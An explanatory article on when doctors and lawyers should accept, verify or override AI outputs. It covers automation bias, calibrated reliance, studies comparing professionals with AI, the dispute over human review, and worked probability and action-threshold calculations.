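# When doctors and lawyers should follow or override AI

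## The choice to accept, check or override an AI output

Doctors, lawyers and judges increasingly work with an AI output already in front of them, such as a diagnosis, a risk score, a research summary or a draft. They still make the decision and are responsible for it, so they must choose whether to accept the output, check it or override it. Psychologists first studied this choice in pilots and plant operators, and researchers in medicine and law have since taken it up.

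A radiologist sees nothing wrong on a screening mammogram, but the AI software has marked a faint patch in the left breast. A lawyer with a brief due on Friday receives a memo from an AI research assistant, with eleven citations and a conclusion that suits the client. Each must decide whether to accept, check or override the AI's output.

Doctors and lawyers can accept an AI output, verify it or override it. A person who adopts the output in place of their own answer, or without forming one, *defers* to it. *Verifying* the output means testing it against an independent source, such as the patient, the record or the cited judgment. *Overriding* it means deciding against it after seeing it.

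The consequences of each choice differ for the radiologist and the lawyer. If the radiologist accepts a false flag, a healthy woman goes through more imaging, perhaps a biopsy, and weeks of worry. If the radiologist overrides a true one, a cancer keeps growing until it is found. Comparing earlier mammograms or asking a colleague takes minutes but may not settle the question, because the conclusive test is a biopsy. The lawyer who accepts the memo saves a day but risks a court sanction if one of the cases does not exist. Rejecting the memo means paying for the research again. Opening eleven judgments is tedious but establishes whether they exist and support the memo. "Always verify" is therefore sound advice for the lawyer's citations but much less helpful to the radiologist, who cannot send every flagged patient for a biopsy.

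Accepting wrong output has caused harm. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of automated heart tracings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drug treatment in a tenth.

Some people doubt that professionals should have the final say. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and their co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosing and prescribing, and that keeping a human in the loop may make results worse. In a survey that EMARKETER cited alongside the article, 99% of physicians said physicians should keep final authority,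 but this preference isn't evidence that they are right more often than AI.

### The tools and how widely professionals use them

The evidence concerns three kinds of tool. A *risk score* is a number estimating how likely an outcome is, such as a patient returning to hospital or a defendant failing to appear in court. Most American hospitals already run such scores inside their electronic records. Users can check little about a score in a single case, because one patient's outcome can't prove a 20% risk estimate right or wrong.

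*Image readers* mark or classify findings on scans and photographs. They make up most of the medical AI authorised in the United States. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) counted 1,039 imaging tools, nearly 80% of all the AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration had authorised. An image reader often marks a spot on the image, which the radiologist can then check.

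The newest tools are assistants built on a *large language model* (LLM), an AI system that produces text, such as a diagnosis with reasons or a legal memo. Without retrieval, an LLM answers from what it learned in training and may invent its references. With *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), the system first fetches documents and then answers from them with citations. The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* describes how OpenEvidence, a popular assistant for American clinicians, does this with a curated set of sources. Somebody still has to check the citations, because a real document may not contain what the answer attributes to it. It is also unclear whether specialist tools are better than general-purpose ones. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* describes the dispute over a study in which general-purpose models outscored OpenEvidence on benchmarks,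 and notes that there is little independent evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients' outcomes.

Doctors and lawyers now commonly use AI. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 81% of US physicians reported "awareness or use" of AI in their practice, but only 72% had built at least one use into their work. In the same survey, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. More than half of physicians were using AI daily by November, according to figures from the vendor Doximity reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026).

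Records of what clinicians type into AI tools are more informative than surveys. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an analysis of 270 million queries to OpenEvidence, whose monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Just over half (51.9%) concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are least likely to notice a wrong answer.

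Among lawyers, the State Bar of Texas (2026) found that AI use had risen from 30% of attorneys in 2024 to 62%. Of those users, 63% used ChatGPT, a general-purpose tool, and 30% used Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most popular tool made for law. Results from other surveys vary widely. Mach (2026), in *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022*, reported on a survey of law school alumni that counted only regular use at work. *Scaling up*, from LexisNexis, which sells legal AI, gives 94% for UK legal professionals. Much of the gap probably comes from who answered and what counted as use.

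### Over-reliance, under-reliance and calibration

*Over-reliance* means following AI advice that is wrong, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy patient because of the AI's box. *Under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring AI advice that is correct, as when a radiologist dismisses a box around a real tumour.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse was relying on a machine too much, so that operators monitored it poorly or made biased decisions. Disuse was neglecting a machine that could have helped, commonly because of false alarms. Abuse was when designers and managers automated a function without due regard for how people would then perform, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remained. They argued that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse. The same can happen with AI in a hospital that allows thirty seconds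 for each flagged scan. A radiologist who accepts the flags without checking them properly is relying on the AI too much, but the hospital's time limit made that likely.

These definitions depend on how the single case turned out, and even a sensible policy will produce some bad cases. Suppose an AI tool is right on 95 questions in 100 and a lawyer working alone is right on 80. A lawyer who follows the tool every time will over-rely five times but still get 15 more questions right than by working alone. A trial's count of over-reliance errors therefore does not show that people should have trusted the tool less, unless they had some way of telling which answers were wrong.

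*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. The term describes how people reach a decision, so a doctor who accepts advice unread shows automation bias even when the advice is right. It is one of several causes of over-reliance, and a doctor who carefully checks the record and finds nothing amiss can still follow bad advice.

The goal is *calibrated reliance*, which means following advice more when it is more likely to be right. *Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, separates two ideas that this phrase combines. Calibration is how well a person's trust in a system matches what the system can do; too much trust is overtrust, and too little is distrust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. A doctor who accepts 90% of the output of a tool that is right 90% of the time looks perfectly calibrated, but every answer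 the doctor rejects could be correct. Researchers therefore also measure how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right, known as relative AI reliance (RAIR), and how often they keep their own answer when the AI is wrong, known as relative self-reliance (RSR).

Under-reliance on AI deserves more attention than it gets. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans, heart tracings and endoscopy. The clinicians gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Average accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points, appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%, and disuse (under-reliance) was more common and more harmful than misuse (over-reliance). Answering first may explain part of the under-reliance, because people tend to stick to a diagnosis they have just committed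 to.

### Errors of commission and omission

Experiments in which the machine acts as an alarm show that people can over-rely on it in two ways. They may follow a wrong prompt, which is an error of *commission*, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, which is an error of *omission*.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 undergraduates fly simulated flights in which they had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them. Students without the aid, who had to watch the gauges throughout, missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, though they knew that the instruments were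 always accurate and the aid was not.

The students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses in 100 against 83.68 for those without it, so the aid was worth having despite the new errors it caused. They underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed it when their own instruments contradicted it. Overrating the aid therefore does not explain their commission errors.

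Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found that medical students missed dangerous drugs more often with wrong alerts than with no alerts. They gave 120 senior students nine prescribing scenarios, each containing one drug that the patient should not have. The students missed that drug in 49.1% of scenarios with no alerts and 8.3% with correct alerts. When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one, they missed the danger in 77.8% of scenarios and withheld the safe drug in 64.3%. A drug reference was available on the same screen, and the students had instructions to double-check the alerts against it. The effect is large, but the participants were students, and the false alarm in each faulty scenario may have drawn attention away from the real problem. Opening the reference is not always enough, since Lyell and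 colleagues also cite earlier work in which people consulted all the information they needed and still followed the wrong prompt.

Omission errors are harder to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts a check. The 2019 paper *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the system reports a case as normal. Similarly, a lawyer who opens all eleven citations in the memo will find an invented case, but not an adverse ruling that the memo left out.

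### Sensitivity, specificity and base rate

The chance that a person flagged by the tool has the condition depends on three numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag. The *base rate* is the share of people examined who have the condition. For example, a hypothetical image reader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity might screen 1,000 people, 1% of whom have cancer.

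| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The tool catches nine cancers out of ten, yet only 9 of its 108 flags are right, about 8%. The general formula for the share of correct flags is:

(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

In a clinic where 20% of patients have cancer, the same tool correctly flags 180 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flags 80, so 69% of its flags are right.

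Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse to false alarms of this kind. They argued that designers often choose the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate, and that operators then learn to ignore the alarm. For the same reason, an override rate alone is almost useless for judging whether the overrides were correct. A radiologist in the screening programme who dismissed 99 of the 108 flags might have made no mistakes, or might have dismissed every cancer the tool found. Knowing which would require the true diagnoses.

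### When nobody learns the right answer

Doctors often learn the correct diagnosis eventually, from a biopsy, the patient's recovery or decline, or a tumour found at the next screen. The record is incomplete, because doctors usually order the conclusive test for patients they already suspect have the disease, and it may take years to discover that a flag was wrongly dismissed. But whether a patient had cancer is generally a matter of fact, and researchers can design studies around such facts. Lyell and colleagues used expert advisers to help design scenarios in which one drug was unambiguously wrong and the rest were unambiguously safe.

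Some legal questions have definite answers, such as whether a cited judgment exists, whether it contains the quoted sentence, and what day a filing is due. If a lawyer strikes out an AI-supplied case because no court ever decided it, the override was right and anyone can confirm it.

Much of what lawyers and judges decide can't be checked against a known correct answer. Competent lawyers disagree about which of two arguments is stronger or whether a clause is reasonable. Winning a case with one draft doesn't show that it was the better one, since the rejected draft might have won too. Parties settle many disputes before any court rules, and an appeal only adds the view of a higher court, whose judges may also disagree. When a judge overrides a high risk score and releases a defendant, the court can at least find out whether the defendant comes back, but it can't find out whether a detained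 defendant would have come back.

The terms over-reliance and under-reliance assume that advice is right or wrong, so they don't clearly apply to questions without a settled answer. A researcher can ask a panel of lawyers to grade the work, but the grades then measure agreement with the panel, which may share the blind spots of the person it is grading. Saying that a lawyer "correctly" overrode an AI memo on a contested point of law therefore means, at most, that other lawyers would have done the same or that the lawyer had checked the sources and had good reasons.

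## Finding out whether the AI or the professional is more accurate

A hospital or law firm that wants a rule for when staff should defer to an AI tool needs to know how often the tool and the professional are each right on the task, and whether they make mistakes on the same cases. The figures have to come from the kind of case the staff see, with the tool and the professional each working from the information they would have in practice. A dermatologist can feel a mole and ask when it changed, while an AI that reads images has only the photograph. A lawyer may remember something the client mentioned on the phone that nobody typed into the AI research assistant.

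When an AI and a professional make errors on different cases, their errors are *complementary*, because each could correct the other. Suppose an AI tool is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a doctor is right on 800, and their errors are unrelated.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Doctor wrong | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

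The AI and the doctor disagree on 260 cases. Someone who always chose the right answer in those cases would get 980 of the 1,000 right, well above either alone. But if the doctor were also wrong on all 100 cases the AI got wrong, no way of choosing between their answers could get more than 900 right, and the doctor's review could only waste time or make the results worse.

Even with unrelated errors, the doctor has to be good at picking. If the shared answer stands whenever the two agree, the number of cases the pair gets right is:

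720 + (80 × RSR) + (180 × RAIR)

Here, relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often the doctor keeps the right answer in the 80 cases where only the doctor was right, and relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often the doctor switches to the AI's answer in the 180 where only the AI was right. A doctor who keeps the right answer in half of the 80 must switch in more than 140 of the 180, a RAIR above 78%, for the pair to be more accurate than the AI alone.

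### Testing the tool on local cases

Staff can fill in that table for their own work. They take consecutive recent cases, including routine ones, and write down their own answers before anyone sees the AI's answers to the same cases. Someone who has seen neither set of answers then determines the correct answer from the biopsy, the patient's later course or, in law, the judgments themselves. A law firm might use closed research questions and have a senior lawyer list the controlling authorities in advance. This would show whether the cases cited in each memo exist and which important ones it missed, but not whose argument was better.

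A small test can easily mislead, because only the cases where the AI and the doctor disagree show which is more accurate. At the accuracies above, 50 cases would produce about 13 disagreements, with the AI right in nine and the doctor in four. Two equally accurate readers would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. With 200 cases, the split would be about 36 to 16, which two equally accurate readers would rarely produce.

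Published comparisons are a poor substitute for a local test. Many use *vignettes*, written case summaries whose writers have already decided which facts matter. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 evaluation by Hager and colleagues that used 2,400 real cases and scored models on gathering information, interpreting laboratory results and following guidelines, as well as on diagnosis. Good diagnostic accuracy did not guarantee adequate performance on the other tasks.

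A test can also mislead when its cases differ from those the professional usually sees. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, on which 21 physicians averaged 20%. The journal picks such cases for being extreme, the physicians were generalists, and the researchers barred them from using search engines or asking colleagues. The result is therefore little evidence of how the system would compare with doctors on common complaints such as coughs and sore knees. Even results from ordinary patients may not apply in another setting, because a tool that detects advanced disease in a referral hospital may miss the milder disease that a family doctor sees.

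A test that gives the AI and the doctor the same summary of a case doesn't account for differences in the information each would have in practice. By asking, a doctor may learn that a patient takes over-the-counter sleeping pills, which an AI tool will miss if they aren't in the hospital file it reads. But the tool can read 300 pages of old notes, which a doctor with ten minutes won't do.

Finally, models are replaced so quickly that by the time a journal publishes a trial, the model it tested may no longer be in use. A department should therefore keep its test cases and rerun them whenever the vendor changes the model. It should also keep them off the internet, so that they don't end up in a later model's training data.

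### People and AI together, compared with either alone

The broadest evidence on combining people and AI comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

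The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale, *Hedges' g*:

g ≈ (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and g includes a slight correction for small samples. If a test has a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points.

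People with AI scored higher than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people working without it. But the combination scored lower than whichever was better in each experiment, the people alone or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, an organisation that cared only about the measured score would have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

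People and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave similar participants the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
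|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If the people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given about 95% accuracy on the birds and 88% on the reviews. The people classifying birds achieved most of that possible gain. The people judging reviews did worse than the AI alone, even though they had plenty of room to improve on it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. This guess fits both results.

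These averages combine experiments on doctors, students and online crowdworkers, and the results varied enormously. Margondai and colleagues note that most of the AI systems were simple classifiers that predate current language models. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis, found that most of the studies overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants how their cases turned out. Studies that gave this feedback showed somewhat better combined results, although the difference was tentative. A radiologist who gets biopsy results back for a year may learn a tool's weaknesses in a way that a crowdworker could not.

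The pattern persists with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October 2026 for generative AI only, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by a g of 0.53. Only 171 of those results allowed a comparison with AI alone, and in these the combination did worse, by 0.35, than the better of people alone and AI alone. Most of this research therefore can't show whether the human was helping the AI or holding it back. The human checks on the agents' work were also small. The combination did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, which hints that having a person re-decide everything is a bad arrangement.

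Average accuracy isn't always the right measure. Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024 that a rare error in radiology or bail decisions can do severe harm. A human who prevents a few such errors may be worth keeping even if average accuracy drops a little.

### Physicians with GPT-4, and the newer comparisons

The best-known medical trials started the debate about whether doctors' involvement makes AI less accurate. They tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced, so their results are out of date.

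Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use ordinary resources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and each physician had an hour for up to six difficult vignettes based on real patients. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning, including the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the next tests to order. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a plausible range of −4 to 8.

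GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the graders' scale for reasoning, which is not the share of diagnoses it got right. The score came from a secondary analysis of just three runs, with a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand, while many of the physicians had hardly used a chatbot. The physicians may have gained so little because they prompted GPT-4 poorly or because they tended to dismiss correct suggestions that clashed with their first impression, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested neither explanation. Goh and colleagues warned against using the result to justify diagnosis without a physician, since human clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in each vignette.

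GPT-4 helped physicians more when they were deciding what to do next. In the follow-up trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2025), 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about five vignettes. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. But Bokov and colleagues report that they did no better than GPT-4 alone. Physicians in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues also did no better than the AI alone, although both ways of sharing the work with it produced better results than ordinary resources.

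Comparisons with later systems show wider gaps. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. A group of 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. In another, physicians compared Google's medical chatbot AMIE with human doctors in 159 simulated consultations. They rated AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, against 50% for the doctors. Neither comparison shows how well a doctor would have done with the system's help.

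Few comparisons involve real patients. In a 2023 randomised trial described in Medical Economics, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. This is strong evidence for letting software adjust insulin in such patients, but the trial didn't test whether AI can diagnose problems such as the cause of breathlessness.

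For desk work more generally, Margondai and colleagues discuss OpenAI's GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals rated the best 2025 model's output as good as or better than a human expert's on just under half of the tasks. Models have improved since, but a law firm can't judge how well a tool handles the firm's own research questions from an average over 44 occupations.

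### The dispute over human review

In August 2026, *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* by Vinod Khosla, Emanuel, Neal Khosla and Abe Baker-Butler. The article claims that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by the guidelines and managing chronic disease. It argues against human review on the grounds that when AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also beats the two together. The authors expect the gap to grow as models improve and doctors lose skills, and they expect autonomous AI to be ready for some workflows by 2030. Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an AI clinic company that Neal Khosla runs. Those interests are a reason to check the evidence closely, but they don't make the argument wrong.

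The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians and so has its own stake, rejects the conclusion. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, questioned whether performing a diagnostic test is practicing medicine at all. The AMA's new framework lists human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of technology among a physician's lasting duties. Whyte also objected that some of the studies used as evidence are simulations and that some contradict the paper's conclusion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026).

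Whyte has a point about the simulations, and the *JAMA* authors concede it. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) adds that nearly all the data come from vignettes and simulated tasks. The *JAMA* authors also accept that a few recent studies found physicians matching or beating AI, for instance on cases with atypical features. They make an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists there.

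Robert Wachter, a physician whose book favours AI-aided doctors, made the objection more precise. He agrees that AI will often outperform humans "given a curated set of facts", and that doctors may sometimes get in the way, but he doubts that patients know which facts to give. He cites an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received a clinical vignette. In Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople were passing on somebody else's symptoms, and that a go-between may turn "the worst headache of my life" into "a bad headache", which an actual patient wouldn't do. That is a fair criticism of the study, but it doesn't show that real patients would do well.

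Their better evidence is a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients in an online chat and then recommended treatment. Physicians who saw the same patients, with the AI's recommendations available, made worse recommendations than the AI did. This counters the claim that AI wins only on tidy vignettes, but it supports a narrower conclusion than they want. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses what appears to be the same study and points out that it covered simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, in virtual urgent care. The AI also gave no answer in about a fifth of cases, so a person has to see those patients.

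The claim that physicians worsen the results of a better AI has more support than the AMA acknowledges. The *JAMA* article does apply a double standard. According to epocrates, it dismisses an 83-study meta-analysis that found no clear advantage for AI because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT, yet it relies on the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, whose experiments are even older. But the October 2026 update found the same shortfall with generative AI, so the age of those experiments does not support the case for human review.

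Medicine is more than diagnosis. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* explains that a treatment plan must take account of the patient's preferences and what the local health system can provide. But a doctor can discuss those things with a patient without re-deciding whether the nodule is cancer. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports a similar position from the physicians Parsons and Rodman, who accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They want clinicians to stay accountable for treatment because somebody has to weigh the patient's circumstances and take responsibility for the outcome. This argument for human responsibility would hold even if human review never caught an error.

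Human review looks like a weak safety check. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues that it depends on busy clinicians being able to care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex AI systems. The evidence on automation bias gives little reason to believe they can.

Letting doctors freely overrule AI will probably reduce accuracy on defined tasks where the AI has proved clearly better using the information it would have in practice. But the evidence doesn't show that patients would be healthier without the doctor. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task and seldom measured patient outcomes. Nobody has yet run a trial that would settle the question for a whole consultation with a sick patient.

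### Four zones for arranging the work

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (*NEJM AI*, 2026) use relative accuracy and complementary errors to define four zones, each with its own workflow. They don't give a general verdict for or against human review. The 1,000-case example shows why accuracy alone isn't enough to decide how to arrange the work.

If the AI is more accurate on a task and the doctor makes all of its mistakes plus others, the doctor can't improve its answers. Reviewing every case then takes time, and each mistaken override lowers accuracy, so it makes more sense to let the AI decide and audit a sample. If the doctor catches cases that the AI misses, review can be worthwhile, provided that the department has a way to send the doctor those cases and not the rest.

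When the doctor is more accurate but the AI makes mistakes on different cases, the AI's answer is useful as a second opinion, as it was for the people classifying birds. If the AI is wrong on every case the doctor gets wrong, its advice can't improve the diagnosis, and the only reason to use it is to save time.

Average scores are not enough to classify a task. GPT-4 scored well above the physicians on Goh and colleagues' vignettes, but the medians don't show whether physicians caught anything it missed. A hospital needs all four counts from a table like the one above for each task, since the same tool may be better than the hospital's doctors at listing diagnoses and worse at noticing that a patient is getting sicker. It also needs to count again after each model update, because a tool that was once a good second opinion may have become more accurate than the doctor consulting it.

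## Working out which side to take in a disagreement

Counts from local tests show which side is usually right when an AI and a professional disagree. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the AI was right in 180 of the 260 disagreements, or 69%, so a doctor who knew nothing else about a case should guess that the AI was right. But doctors and lawyers usually have to decide whether to do something, such as order a scan or file a claim early, rather than just guess who is right. It can be sensible to act on a warning even if it is probably false.

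### The action threshold

The *action threshold* is the probability above which acting is better than not acting. It depends on the harm of acting needlessly (H), such as a drug's side effects in a patient who doesn't have the disease, and the benefit of acting rightly (B), which is how much better off a patient with the disease is for taking the drug. If the probability of disease is p, acting is better on average when:

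p × B > (1 − p) × H

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > H ÷ (H + B)

If a treatment does four times as much good to a patient with the disease as it does harm to one without it, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. If a further test does 49 times as much good as harm, its threshold is 2%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives malaria as a real example of a low threshold. Malaria kills quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it isn't very probable. Doctors want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

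The same calculation works for some legal decisions. Suppose an AI research tool gives a filing deadline a month earlier than the lawyer's own. Rushing the filing would cost an extra $500, and missing the deadline would lose a claim worth $50,000. H is $500 and B is $49,500, so the threshold is 1%. A lawyer who is 95% sure of the later date should still file early, unless there is time to look up the rule.

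Patients may weigh the harms differently from their doctors. If a patient minds the side effects of the treatment with the 20% threshold twice as much as the doctor assumed, H doubles from 1 to 2. B falls from 4 to 3, because patients with the disease suffer the side effects too. The threshold rises to 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 40%. A doctor and patient who agree on the probability of disease can therefore still disagree about treatment.

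Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues warn in *The threshold model revisited* (2018) that the formula double-counts when the "disease" is the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as another blood clot in someone who has already had one. Doctors should then compare the risk of the event with the harm of treatment divided by the share of events that treatment prevents. If a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, and a bleed is as bad as a clot, treatment is worthwhile when the risk of a clot exceeds 2.5%. This version suits the many AI risk scores that predict events instead of diagnosing a condition.

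### Combining two opinions

To use the threshold, a doctor needs one probability that takes account of both opinions. A *likelihood ratio* shows how much an opinion should change the probability. It is the share of people with the disease who get a given result, divided by the share of people without the disease who get it:

- positive result: sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)
- negative result: (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

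The doctor converts the base rate into odds, multiplies the odds by each likelihood ratio, and converts the result back into a probability.

In an invented example, 5% of patients have a disease, which is odds of 1 to 19. The AI has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so its positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. The clinician has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so a negative opinion has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22. If the AI flags a patient and the clinician sees nothing wrong, the odds are:

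(1 ÷ 19) × 9 × 0.22 ≈ 0.105

That is a probability of about 9.5%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 10,000 patients, 500 have the disease. The AI flags 450 of them, and the clinician clears 90 of those. Of the 9,500 without the disease, the AI flags 950, and the clinician clears 855 of those. So 90 of the 945 patients whom the AI flags and the clinician clears have the disease.

A 9.5% probability is above the 2% threshold for the further test but below the 20% threshold for the risky treatment, so the patient should have the test but not the treatment. The probability would be 32% based on the AI's flag alone, which is high enough to treat, and 1.2% based on the clinician's opinion alone, which is too low even for the test.

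| AI | Clinician | Probability of disease | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 79% | Treat |
| Positive | Negative | 9.5% | Test |
| Negative | Positive | 4.5% | Test |
| Negative | Negative | 0.1% | Neither |

In this example, the patient gets the treatment only if both opinions are positive, and gets the test if either is positive. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call the first rule diagnostic skepticism and the second diagnostic alertness. They note that requiring both opinions to be positive may be more accurate when a disease is rare, and accepting either may be more accurate when it is common. If half of the patients in the example had the disease, a patient flagged by the AI but judged negative by the clinician would have a 67% probability of having it, and treatment would be right despite the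 disagreement.

Many AI tools give a score instead of a yes or no, and a score of 0.97 is stronger evidence than 0.55 even if the software labels both "positive". Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that reducing graded results to yes or no leads doctors to test too little, because the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Likelihood ratios for ranges of the score, where a vendor can supply them, are better than a single pair of figures.

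People don't do this calculation well in their heads. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment in which 377 US residents estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI recommendation, and then revised their estimate. A recommendation with a likelihood ratio of 9 should move someone from 50% to 90%, but only from 2% to about 16%. Participants instead changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted something they were nearly sure of, and less when they were unsure. This held even among those who were told how accurate the AI was. Doctors may do better on scans than the public does on faces, but a department would be wise to work out a table like the one above in advance.

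### When the AI and the clinician make the same mistakes

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is correct only if the two opinions are independent among patients with the same true condition. For example, when a patient is healthy, the clinician must be no more likely to raise a false alarm when the AI has raised one than when it has not. This assumption often fails when both look at the same image, because an old scar may look like a tumour to both.

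Suppose half of the clinician's false alarms in the example are on patients the AI also wrongly flagged. The two then wrongly flag the same 475 healthy patients, instead of 95, and still correctly flag the same 360 sick ones. When they agree that a patient has the disease, the probability that they are right is 43%, not the 79% in the table. The simple product is too high because it counts the scar twice.

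Shared false alarms also make the clinician's negative opinion less reassuring, which raises the probability of disease in the disagreement from 9.5% to 16%. The patient should still be tested rather than treated, but with a treatment threshold of 12%, the simple product would have led to the wrong decision. If the AI and the clinician also miss the same cancers, the probability falls again, so a hospital can't guess the correction. It has to count how often patients with each combination of opinions turned out to have the disease.

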